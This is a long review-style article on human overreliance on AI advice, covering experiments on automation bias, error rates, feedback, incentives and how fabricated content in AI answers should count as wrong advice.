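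The officer may well follow both the tempting error, because she already half believed it, and the accounting error, because she has no means of catching it. The mix of errors in a test can therefore determine the result. If she follows 70% of tempting errors and 5% of absurd ones, a test with eight tempting errors and two absurd ones gives a rate of 57%. A test with two tempting errors and eight absurd ones gives 18%, although her judgement is the same.

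Shaw and Nave's puzzles were designed to suggest the wrong answers, which made those answers very tempting. In medical imaging, how tempting an error is can depend on the reader's expertise. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, including unusual but harmless-looking branches of arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 readings in each condition, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

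Experience protected people less well in a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experts may spot errors at once in one task and find them convincing in another, so expertise alone is not enough to predict how often somebody will follow wrong advice.

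People also judge a system by the kind of mistakes it makes. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared two kinds of decision aid. One erred only where people err, and the other erred only where most people are right. Participants found the aids with human-like errors more useful, even though an aid that makes the same mistakes as people can't correct them.

Two recent experiments found little sign that a glaring mistake puts people off later advice. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on either the simplest or the most complex of ten diagrams. Participants then bid money to use the tool themselves. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily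 be chance. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who had just held firm against advice that contradicted a strong belief moved less toward the next recommendation, but the difference was under one percentage point.

### False positives and false negatives

Errors also differ in how much harm they would do if they were real. Telling a healthy patient that she is ill is a false positive, and missing a disease is a false negative. Vicente and Matute (2026) expected people to accept an AI's false positives more readily, because a missed disease seems worse than a false alarm. They tested this at the University of Deusto in Spain and describe the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

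Participants played doctors who had to decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A fictitious AI labelled each of 60 samples "positive" or "negative". It mislabelled ten of them, always those with a narrow 60/40 split between the colours. For half the participants a dark majority meant disease, and for the other half a light majority did. The same sample could therefore be a false positive for one person and a false negative for another, which would be hard to arrange with natural errors.

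In the first experiment, the 175 students followed false positives more than false negatives. Vicente and Matute had not planned this comparison, so they tested it in two further experiments with 198 and 243 people. In the second experiment, some participants read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

| Experiment 2 | AI made false positives | AI made false negatives |
|---|---|---|
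| No warning: samples misclassified | 35% | 24% |
| Warning: samples misclassified | 15% | 19% |

These figures cover only the samples that the AI mislabelled. The kind of error had no statistically significant effect in the second experiment (p = 0.27) or the third (p = 0.06), though the experiments don't rule out a modest difference. They are also weak evidence of what doctors would do, because the participants were laypeople who faced no consequences for either mistake, and no patient could come to harm. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may not have treated one mistake as worse than the other.

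The third experiment shows more clearly how often people follow errors they could have caught. The 78 people who classified the samples without AI got only 4% of the critical samples wrong. People who saw the AI's labels got 35% wrong, or 32% if they had read the warning. So the AI's errors led people to misclassify about three in ten critical samples that they would otherwise have got right. Results varied very widely between participants, which suggests that some followed most of the wrong labels while many followed few or none. More than 80% of those with the AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its advice.

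Some participants kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. Participants who had used the AI then misclassified 24% of the same kind of sample if they had not read the warning and 15% if they had, while those who had never had the AI misclassified 6%. The warning reduced errors in the second experiment but made no clear difference in the third while the AI was still on.

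Even here, the errors were plausible, because the AI mislabelled samples near the boundary, where the two colours were hardest to tell apart. Fewer people would probably have followed it if it had mislabelled samples with an 80/20 split, which participants almost never got wrong.

### Film questions that the AI gets wrong

All these experiments gave participants a task that called for an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on what happens when people can decline to answer. The experiments used selected errors.

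Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Such details rarely appear in online text, so language models often invent an answer. Participants typed their answers in their own words. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and replies such as "I don't know" as declining to answer, and counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

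In Study 1a, 314 people worked either alone or with the option of sending each question to Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun. People working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 people, using three stored answers from the same model for each question. The share of questions declined was 44% among people working alone and 3% among those who could ask the AI.

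The other three experiments added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 2 asked for confidence ratings. Study 3 dropped them and reminded people of the payments before every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Study | Payments | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
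|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI were much less accurate and much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence without payments was 29.6 out of 100 for those working alone and 75.9 for those with the AI. With payments, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

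Payments made people rely somewhat less on the AI. In Study 2, participants consulted it on 4.93 of the six questions with payments and 5.44 without, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17% when payments were offered. Payments did not significantly increase declining in that study, with or without the AI, but they did in Study 3, where reminders made the payments harder to forget. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but none of the three experiments supported this.

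Fewer consultations can't explain the whole improvement in accuracy, because payments also helped in Study 4, where people got the advice without asking. More people must have overruled the advice there. They may have relied on memory or looked up the answer elsewhere, but the researchers did not record this.

### Wrong advice from a tool that people think is reliable

People often have good reason to follow AI advice, which makes it hard to tell sensible delegation from overreliance. Marcoccia and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by making the advice almost always wrong. They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool therefore can't explain why people declined less often.

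This holds only from the researchers' point of view. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but participants did not know that. They may have used chatbots that answered most of their everyday questions correctly, and nothing in the procedure indicated that this one would fail. Many of them may therefore have decided reasonably by the strategy-graded standard, which judges people on the evidence available to them. They also could not easily have learned during the task that the tool was unreliable. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who received no feedback followed a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time. People who received feedback followed the wrong model 21% of the time and the right one 67% of the time.

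The experiments also lack a condition in which the advice was usually right. If good advice reduced refusals to answer by just as much, the finding would be that people stop saying "I don't know" once somebody has given them an answer, which is often the purpose of giving one. A group given the same wrong answers by a person or a website would help show whether AI has any special effect.

The experiments do not estimate how often AI gives wrong answers, as Marcoccia and colleagues make clear. They tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the rest. Two of the 18 stored answers used in the experiments also contain a detail that the researchers' key accepts (a white uniform and a green turtle). Somebody who copied the AI every time could therefore score about 11%, close to the 10% that participants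 with the AI scored in Study 2 without payments, so some of those participants' few correct answers may have come from the advice.

### What declining does to the definition of overreliance

When people have to choose an answer, wrong advice can do harm only by replacing a right answer or confirming a wrong one. If they can decline to answer, wrong advice can also lead someone who would have declined to give a wrong answer. In Study 2 without payments, people working alone answered about 55% of the questions wrong, and people with the AI about 89%. Of this 34-point rise, 18 points came from people giving fewer right answers and 16 from people declining less often. In Study 4, people declining less often accounted for 33 points of the 53-point rise.

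The usual measures work badly in these cases. Suppose a loan officer can refer difficult applications to a colleague, and an AI gives her wrong advice on 20 applications. Without the advice, she would decide eight correctly, decide four wrongly and refer eight. After seeing it, she keeps six of her eight correct decisions but refers only one application, accepting the AI's wrong answer on the other seven. Her RSR is 75%, because it covers only the eight applications she initially got right. But her wrong decisions have risen from four to 13, and seven of the nine new ones are on applications she would have referred. An experiment without the option to refer would have forced her to guess on the eight applications she wanted to refer, and RSR would have excluded any wrong guesses.

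Whether she should have referred them depends on what each outcome is worth. If declining costs nothing, a person should answer only when

chance of being right > loss for a wrong answer ÷ (gain for a right answer + loss for a wrong answer)

When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, as in the film experiments, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer cost 30 cents instead, the threshold would be 75%. Without payments it is zero, because participants lose nothing by guessing, so those in Studies 1a and 1b had no financial reason to decline.

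By this rule, people answered too readily even without the AI. Participants in Study 2 who worked alone for payments gave more wrong answers than right ones and lost about 7 cents each over the six questions. Those with the AI lost about 38 cents each, but their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100. If they really thought they had a 73.5% chance of being right, they were correct to answer rather than say "I don't know", and their mistake was believing the advice.

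## How the AI's error rate changes measured reliance

The AI's advice was almost always wrong in the film experiments, and about half of it was wrong in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. AI systems that people use at work may be wrong far less often. The rate at which people follow wrong advice doesn't reflect how often they receive it, so two systems whose users follow 80% of wrong advice can do very different amounts of harm.

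### Followed errors per 100 uses

Let e be the AI's error rate, f the share of wrong advice that people follow, and g the share of right advice that they follow. Then:

overall following = (1 − e) × g + e × f

followed errors per 100 uses = 100 × e × f

If people follow 80% of wrong advice and the AI is wrong half the time, they act on 40 errors in every 100 uses. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, they act on 1.6. The table also shows how much correct advice they reject, assuming they follow 90% of it.

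| Error rate | Overall following | Wrong advice followed, per 100 uses | Right advice rejected, per 100 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 40 | 5 |
| 20% | 88.0% | 16 | 8 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 4 | 9.5 |
| 2% | 89.8% | 1.6 | 9.8 |

How often people follow the AI's advice overall hardly changes from the first row to the last, but the number of errors they follow falls by a factor of 25. With the most accurate AI, people reject correct advice about six times as often as they follow wrong advice.

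The error rate can also determine whether a safeguard looks useful. In the LSAT experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting words for which the model's uncertainty was high made people follow unhelpful advice 18 percentage points less often and helpful advice 14 points less often. Suppose people disagree with the AI 100 times, and its advice is unhelpful in half of those cases. Highlighting would stop them from following nine pieces of unhelpful advice and seven pieces of helpful advice, a small net gain. If the advice were unhelpful in only five cases, highlighting would stop them from following about one unhelpful piece and 13 helpful ones. These figures are only an illustration, because the 14-point drop may have been due to chance. But a safeguard that makes people generally warier can look good in an experiment with many errors and do harm with a more accurate system.

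These calculations keep f fixed, but f may change with e. People who often catch an AI's mistakes may become more sceptical, and people who almost never do may stop checking. A more accurate AI also makes different mistakes, which may be harder or easier to spot. An f measured with an AI that errs 50% of the time may therefore not apply to one that errs 2% of the time.

### Why experimenters raise the error rate

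Experimenters raise the error rate because an accurate AI makes too few errors per participant to measure f precisely. In the next table, 100 participants each see 20 pieces of advice, errors occur at random, and participants would follow 80% of wrong advice in the long run.

| Error rate | Wrong advice per participant | Participants who see none | Decisions on wrong advice | Margin of error for f (95%) |
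|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Almost none | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 5% | 1 | 36% | 100 | ±8 points |
| 2% | 0.4 | 67% | 40 | ±12 points |

The margins treat every decision as independent, which exaggerates the benefit of a high error rate. People differ in how readily they follow advice, so ten decisions from one person provide less information about the average than one decision from each of ten people. In the extreme case, if each person either always or never followed wrong advice, showing a participant a second wrong answer from the AI would add no information.

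Researchers need even more trials to calculate RSR for each participant, because RSR counts only cases where the participant's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong. If a participant is right 60% of the time alone and the AI errs 5% of the time whether or not the participant is right, it takes about 333 trials to produce ten usable cases. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, gave each of their 46 participants 120 cases and made half of the advice wrong. They describe the large number of trials as burdensome for participants but necessary, since RAIR and RSR can use only some of the cases.

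The accuracy of the answer key also matters more when AI errors are rare. If the AI is wrong on 2% of cases and the key is wrong on a different 2%, about half of the advice that researchers label wrong will be correct.

### The errors that remain

When a system improves, f can rise even if people treat advice as they did before. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a language model arguing for a wrong answer persuades 82% of people who are 50% confident in the right one, but only 60% of those who are 90% confident. Suppose these figures apply to a loan officer who starts with the right answer on every application that her AI gets wrong. If the developer releases a new version that mostly corrects errors on applications where she is confident, f rises because she is less confident, on average, about the applications the AI still gets wrong.

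| Per 100 applications | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where she is 90% confident | 15 | 1 |
| Errors where she is 50% confident | 5 | 4 |
| Errors she follows | 13.1 | 3.9 |
| Share of errors she follows (f) | 66% | 78% |

She acts on far fewer errors than before, but her f is 12 points higher. A researcher who compared only the two values of f might conclude that she had become less careful.

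There is some evidence that better models make more plausible errors. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports 14 models' results on a set of hard engineering problems. The mid-ranking models' wrong answers were mostly recognisable textbook shortcuts, while two weaker models, Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, mostly failed in ways that fitted no named pattern. An engineer might be more likely to accept a familiar shortcut than a nonsensical calculation, but the scores don't measure this.

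A newer model may also defend its errors better. Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers in their first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its assigned answer, almost always when that answer was false. When a model did this, people who had disagreed with it adopted the assigned answer only 8% of the time, compared with 71% otherwise. On the questions used in the fourth experiment, GPT-4.5 had abandoned its answer in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a false one, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. This difference could raise f by a few points at most. It may not apply to ordinary mistakes, because a model that has not been told to defend an answer may correct it more readily.

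But some of the remaining errors are easy for people to spot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects 544 text and image questions that are easy for people but that leading models still occasionally get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Anyone who looked at the picture would probably reject a wrong count, so f could fall as more of a model's errors come from such questions. But f could also stay high if people use the AI to avoid looking.

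### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues also tested how people respond to different error rates. Its 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. Before seeing each result, they predicted whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents for each correct prediction. Each participant saw the tool fail once, three times or five times, and then read a summary that included its error rate.

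Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Because their bid didn't affect the price, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

| Failures in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Value if the tool kept its demonstrated success rate |
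|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, as the researchers had predicted, but bids fell by only 6 cents, while the value in the last column fell by 20 cents. Part of the gap may arise because participants had to write the prompts themselves. However, someone who thought she had a 60% chance of writing a usable prompt would value the three tools at 27, 21 and 15 cents, which is still twice the observed drop. Participants may also have relied on their past experience with AI, and ten demonstrations are little evidence to weigh against it.

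Bids were about the same whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams. The gap was 2 cents after one failure and 1 cent after three or five. Participants' stated expectations of how useful AI would be fell slightly more when the tool had failed on simple diagrams, so their attitudes may have changed a little without affecting their bids.

The bids measure whether people want to use a tool, not whether they accept its mistakes, so in the formula for followed errors they affect the number of uses rather than f. A tool's poor record could halve how often people use it without changing how likely they are to follow a wrong answer when they do.

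### Learning that an assistant is wrong

Jones and colleagues measured how an assistant's track record affects how people use its answers. In each of their four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered those questions again. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct.

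To give the advisor a track record, the researchers had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers compared how often each group adopted its answer. Some participants learned the right answer after every conversation, and others never did.

The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 participants, all psychology students at one American university. The fourth had 386 American adults, recruited online. Some acted as human advisors, and the other 263 made decisions. The table covers conversations with a language model.

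| Experiment and fifth question | Told the right answers? | Adopted its answer after an all-right record | After a half-right record | After an all-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a question they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: a question they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: a question they were sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: a question they were sure of and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
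| 4: a question they were sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

People who learned the right answers followed an assistant less when it had been wrong before. People who did not learn them followed an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four about as readily as one that had made no errors. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to the two kinds of feedback, and it produced the same pattern.

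In the first experiment, 61% of participants adopted the assistant's fifth answer even after four errors that they knew about. Participants had been very unsure of their own answers, with an average confidence of about 21%, so Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third experiment, where average confidence was 95%, the equivalent estimate was about 3%. Although 21% followed the consistently wrong assistant, this did not differ significantly from the chance estimate. Each of those groups had only about 50 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a real but modest effect.

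People followed the language model often at first, and less after they saw it make errors. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the model on the first question, before it had any record, adopted its answer 83% of the time. By the fifth question, the rate was 90% if the model had made no errors, which was not a significant increase, and 55% if it had made two errors in four questions. A human advisor's record made little difference, with 51% of people adopting the advisor's answer after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisors who knew little about a topic could not explain even a right answer convincingly.

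The third experiment also tested whether people need a conversation to learn from an assistant's record. Some participants saw only a one-line message that gave an answer without argument. With feedback, 25% followed this message after a perfect record and 6% after a consistently wrong one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation made people follow the assistant more, but they seem to have learned from its record in much the same way without it.

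### Noticing errors without becoming wary

Participants without feedback still noticed some of the assistant's errors. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Participants also judged afterwards that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes. But on the fifth question, which they were much less sure about, they followed both assistants equally often.

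Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer without being confident enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. If wrong advice taught participants to be wary, experiments with high error rates would underestimate how often people follow errors from a more accurate system. Without feedback, participants show little sign of learning this wariness, at least over four conversations.

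Feedback is common in experiments but often missing in ordinary use. People tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, and someone who takes its career advice may wait years for a result that also depends on much else. Experiments that reveal the right answer after every question therefore probably overstate how well people adjust to an AI's errors elsewhere.

The experiments can't show how people adjust to an AI that is wrong once in 20 or 50 times, because the assistant was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. Participants also had no financial reason to be accurate, and all five conversations took place in one session.

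### When failures are rare

Human-factors researchers have long worried about the opposite kind of adjustment, which they call complacency. As a machine proves reliable, the people monitoring it may stop checking and miss its occasional failures. Skitka's flight simulation, with 12 failures in 100 events, came closer to these conditions than most advice experiments, and students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. They thought its instructions were wrong about three times as often as they were, so overestimating a machine's reliability can't fully explain complacency.

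Another possible reason is that checking becomes less worthwhile as errors become rarer. To find one error, a person must check two pieces of advice on average when the error rate is 50%, and 50 when it is 2%. If each check takes five minutes, 50 checks take more than four hours.

Suppose a loan officer can check an application for $30 of her time. A check catches 80% of the AI's errors, and each error she misses costs the lender $1,000. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 3.75% ($30 ÷ (0.8 × $1,000)). If the AI errs 10% of the time, she should check every application, and she will follow two errors per 100 applications. If it errs 2% of the time, she should check none, which saves her 100 checks per 100 applications, but two errors will still reach borrowers. The share of the AI's errors she follows (f) is 20% in the first case and 100% in the second.

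The officer in this example is assumed to be rational, so deciding to stop checking would be reasonable. Complacency in the critical sense means checking less than the risk justifies. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know f, the burden of checking, and the harm from missing an error. Skitka's experiment used a single error rate, so it can't show whether students would have checked even less if failures had been rarer.

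### The same error rate, spread differently

Two systems can have the same overall error rate but make errors on different cases. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant diagnosed 60 patients with one AI tool and 60 with another, answering before and after seeing the tool's advice.

The researchers trained one tool on equal numbers of patients with each disease. For the other, they kept only 5% of the cold and influenza patients, so it learned mostly from dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. On new patients, the first tool was right 81.9% of the time and the second 73.2%. But the researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each tool, so participants saw a 50% error rate in both conditions.

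| | Balanced tool | Dengue-heavy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate shown to participants | 50% | 50% |
| RAIR: accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| RSR: kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

Participants resisted the dengue-heavy tool's errors more often, but they also rejected nearly all of its corrections. Von Felten and colleagues think that people detected the bias and stopped relying on the tool. The participants apparently did this without being told any right answers, whereas those in Jones and colleagues' experiments became warier only with feedback. One likely reason is that this tool's errors had a visible pattern. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, so a tool that kept diagnosing it would have looked suspicious.

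The same instructions make the low RAIR of 12% harder to interpret. The cases selected for this tool included a disproportionate number of real dengue patients, so participants who trusted what they had read about the disease would have had good reason to reject some correct advice. The low RAIR may partly reflect this mismatch between the instructions and the cases rather than a failure to recognise good advice.

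The tool also influenced the answers participants gave before seeing its advice on a case. As they worked through the cases with the dengue-heavy tool, they gave dengue as their first answer more often. RAIR and RSR treat the first answer as what a person would have decided without the AI. After dozens of cases, that answer may reflect earlier advice, and neither measure counts this influence.

Reporting error rates for each kind of case would make such results easier to interpret. A diagnostic tool with an overall error rate of 5% might be wrong on 1% of common cases and 80% of rare ones. A person who follows all its advice will do well on average but will misdiagnose most patients with a rare disease.

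### Choosing an error rate

The error rate of the systems people actually use is a natural choice for an experiment, but current models don't have a single error rate. The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which requires a model to be right consistently across a family of four similar questions. The error rate is therefore 2% to 4% if the user needs one right answer, and about 14% if the user needs several.

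Much of this gap comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each of four questions, and its errors are unrelated, it will get all four right only 89% of the time. Similarly, a person who uses an AI for a task with several steps can have a high chance of receiving at least one wrong answer, even if each answer is very likely to be right.

The choice of questions makes an even larger difference. In the engineering tests, four leading models solved all 52 standard problems, but scores on the harder set ranged from 0 to 25 out of 25 across the 14 models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports counting accuracy between 4.6% and 27.5%.

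Error rates also differ between AI products. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a reporter's informal test of three AI systems on questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The settings differed between systems. A paid version of Claude answered all 74 questions correctly. The free version of ChatGPT answered 32 of the 46 mathematics questions correctly, got two wrong and marked 12 answers as unconfirmed. Its error rate in mathematics was 4% if only the two wrong answers count as errors, 6% if the unconfirmed answers are excluded from the total, and 30% if the unconfirmed answers also count as errors.

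| Task | Models | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions, one try (Kelly and colleagues) | Five best | 2–4% |
| The same questions, consistency required | Five best | About 14% on average |
| Standard engineering problems | Four best | 0% |
| Harder engineering problems | All 14 | 0–100% |
| Counting in images (*HumanSightBench*) | Range across models | 72.5–95.4% |
| Entrance-exam mathematics (The Korea Times) | Free ChatGPT | 4%, 6% or 30% |

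None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues looked for simple questions on which a failure would be surprising, and Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong. Choosing new questions this way could keep the measured error rate from falling as models improve. Small tests are also imprecise. A model that solves 23 of the 25 harder engineering problems could have a true error rate anywhere from 2% to 25%.

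The right error rate for an experiment depends on its purpose. A hospital that wants to know how many of a tool's errors its doctors will miss should test the tool on ordinary cases, with errors about as common as they will be in practice. A researcher comparing two kinds of explanation can reasonably use a higher error rate, because a precise comparison needs enough wrong advice. She should then report f and g separately, so that readers can recalculate the results for a lower error rate.

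Researchers could test whether f itself depends on the error rate by showing every participant the same few wrong answers and varying how much of the surrounding advice is wrong. One group might see an overall error rate of 5% and another 50%. Because both groups would see the same wrong answers, a difference in f on those answers would reflect the error rate, not how hard the errors were to spot. Jones and colleagues did something similar with their fifth question, although each participant got a different question, and the assistant never had a record of rare errors.

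The low-error group in such an experiment would need many participants. If 800 people each saw 20 pieces of advice, with exactly one wrong, researchers would have 800 decisions on wrong advice and could estimate an f of 80% to within about three points. They would need to collect 16,000 decisions to get those 800, and they still couldn't calculate a meaningful f for any one person.

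## When fabricated content counts as wrong advice

A prediction that a loan applicant will repay is either right or wrong. A chatbot's answer about the same applicant may include a recommendation, some claims about the applicant and a reference to a study of lending. The recommendation can be right even if one of the claims is false or the study doesn't exist. Researchers who measure how often people follow wrong advice have to decide whether to count such an answer as wrong.

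People often use "hallucination" for at least three faults in generated content. The content can be false about the world, unfaithful to a source it is supposed to report, or fabricated, meaning that the system had no basis for it in either the world or the source.

### False, unfaithful and invented

Suppose an AI system summarises an applicant's file for the loan officer. The summary could contain any of these statements:

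| Statement in the summary | True? | In the file? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| She repaid a car loan in 2021, as the file says | Yes | Yes | None |
| Her employer is the largest in the county, which is common knowledge | Yes | No | Unfaithful |
| She earns $85,000, copied from a file in which a clerk mistyped $58,000 | No | Yes | False |
| She missed two payments, when the file correctly says one | No | No | False and unfaithful |
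| Her landlord wrote a reference, when no such letter exists | No | No | Fabricated, false and unfaithful |
| She has two children, which the system had no way of knowing but which is true | Yes | No | Fabricated and unfaithful |

The statement about the employer is true but missing from the file, so it breaks the rules of a summary without misleading the officer. The salary misleads her even though it follows those rules. The statement about the children is also true and missing from the file, and it differs from the one about the employer only in its origin, because it was a lucky guess.

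For some tasks, the source determines the facts, so an answer that misrepresents the source is also false. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the airline's website gave the correct information elsewhere. An airline sets its own rules, so a chatbot that misreports what the airline has written is also wrong about what the rules are.

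Researchers don't always distinguish these faults. Blanchard and colleagues first describe hallucinations as plausible but inaccurate responses, then define them as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or decision context. The employer's size fits only the second description, and the mistyped salary fits the first better.

A test for fabricated content can also miss other errors. *Proxona* (2024) describes a tool that lets video creators chat with AI-generated members of their audience. Two evaluators tried to trace every video or other piece of channel content mentioned in 203 of the tool's responses, and there were relatively few they couldn't trace. This is good evidence that the responses were faithful to the creators' videos, but a response could have passed the test while making false claims about anything else.

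### From fabricated to wrong

Applying the usual definition of overreliance to fabricated content takes an extra step:

1. The AI's answer contains fabricated content.
2. An answer that contains fabricated content is incorrect advice.
3. A person who accepts incorrect advice overrelies on the AI.

Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, in which the errors include wrong predictions about mazes, invented source material in a writing task and a made-up reply to a question with no answer. Anyone who accepts a wrong prediction about a maze gets the maze wrong. In the writing task, though, participants could copy, add to, edit or correct the AI's text, so "accepting" an error might mean leaving one phrase in a paragraph.

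Fabricated content doesn't make advice wrong in at least three situations. The content may happen to be true, like the applicant's two children. The recommendation may be right even though its support is invented. Or the invented detail may be irrelevant to the decision. The eight-outcome table that researchers use to classify trials doesn't cover these situations, because its only categories for advice are right and wrong.

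### Right answers with invented support

An answer that gives reasons has a conclusion and some support for it, and either can be faulty:

| Recommendation | Support | Example | Wrong, judged by recommendation | Wrong, judged by support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Real | A lawyer learns that a claim is too late, with a real case that says so | No | No |
| Right | Fabricated | The claim is too late, but the case doesn't exist | No | Yes |
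| Wrong | Real | A doctor reads that a patient has pneumonia, with real studies of its symptoms, but the patient has a blood clot in the lung | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Fabricated | The same wrong diagnosis, with invented studies | Yes | Yes |

The lawyer with the invented case can safely tell her client not to sue, but she may be in trouble if she cites the case in court. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings with fabricated citations, and treated these as failures of professional verification rather than excusable errors by a tool. Because the same answer is good advice about whether to sue and bad advice about what to cite, researchers can't label it until they have specified the decision.

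In the doctor's case, by contrast, every study the AI cites is real and accurately described, but the studies don't show that this patient has pneumonia. A researcher who looked only for fabricated content would judge the answer sound, and a doctor who checked the references might trust the diagnosis more.

### Bird identifications with faulty explanations

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested all four combinations in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (XAI means explainable AI). They asked 136 people, many of them from birding and conservation groups, to identify the birds in 12 photographs. For each photograph, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's identification with an explanation, and answered again. The researchers used a short test to class 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts.

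The AI's identification could be right or wrong, and its explanation could be correct or incorrect. Each participant saw three photographs for each of the four combinations, so the AI was right half the time, although it had been right on 86% of the 1,864 images from which the researchers drew. For the explanation, some participants read a sentence about the bird's features, and the others saw the three photographs that the system rated most similar.

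Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the bird species the AI had named, even if the AI had named the wrong one. A correct explanation could therefore support a wrong identification, much as real studies can support a wrong diagnosis. One false detail, such as a grey head on a species that doesn't have one, made a sentence incorrect. A set of three example photographs was incorrect if at least two showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

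Among experts who saw example photographs, wrong advice was more harmful when the explanation was correct. When these experts started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the explanation was incorrect, but only 29% if it was correct. Morrison and colleagues suggest that three matching pictures were convincing, whereas mismatched ones made people doubt the AI.

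Some of the "incorrect" photographs raised doubts about the AI's answer and also showed the right one. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, and all three examples showed Tennessee Warblers. They counted as incorrect because they didn't match the AI's answer. Part of the 28-point difference may therefore come from explanations that revealed the correct answer.

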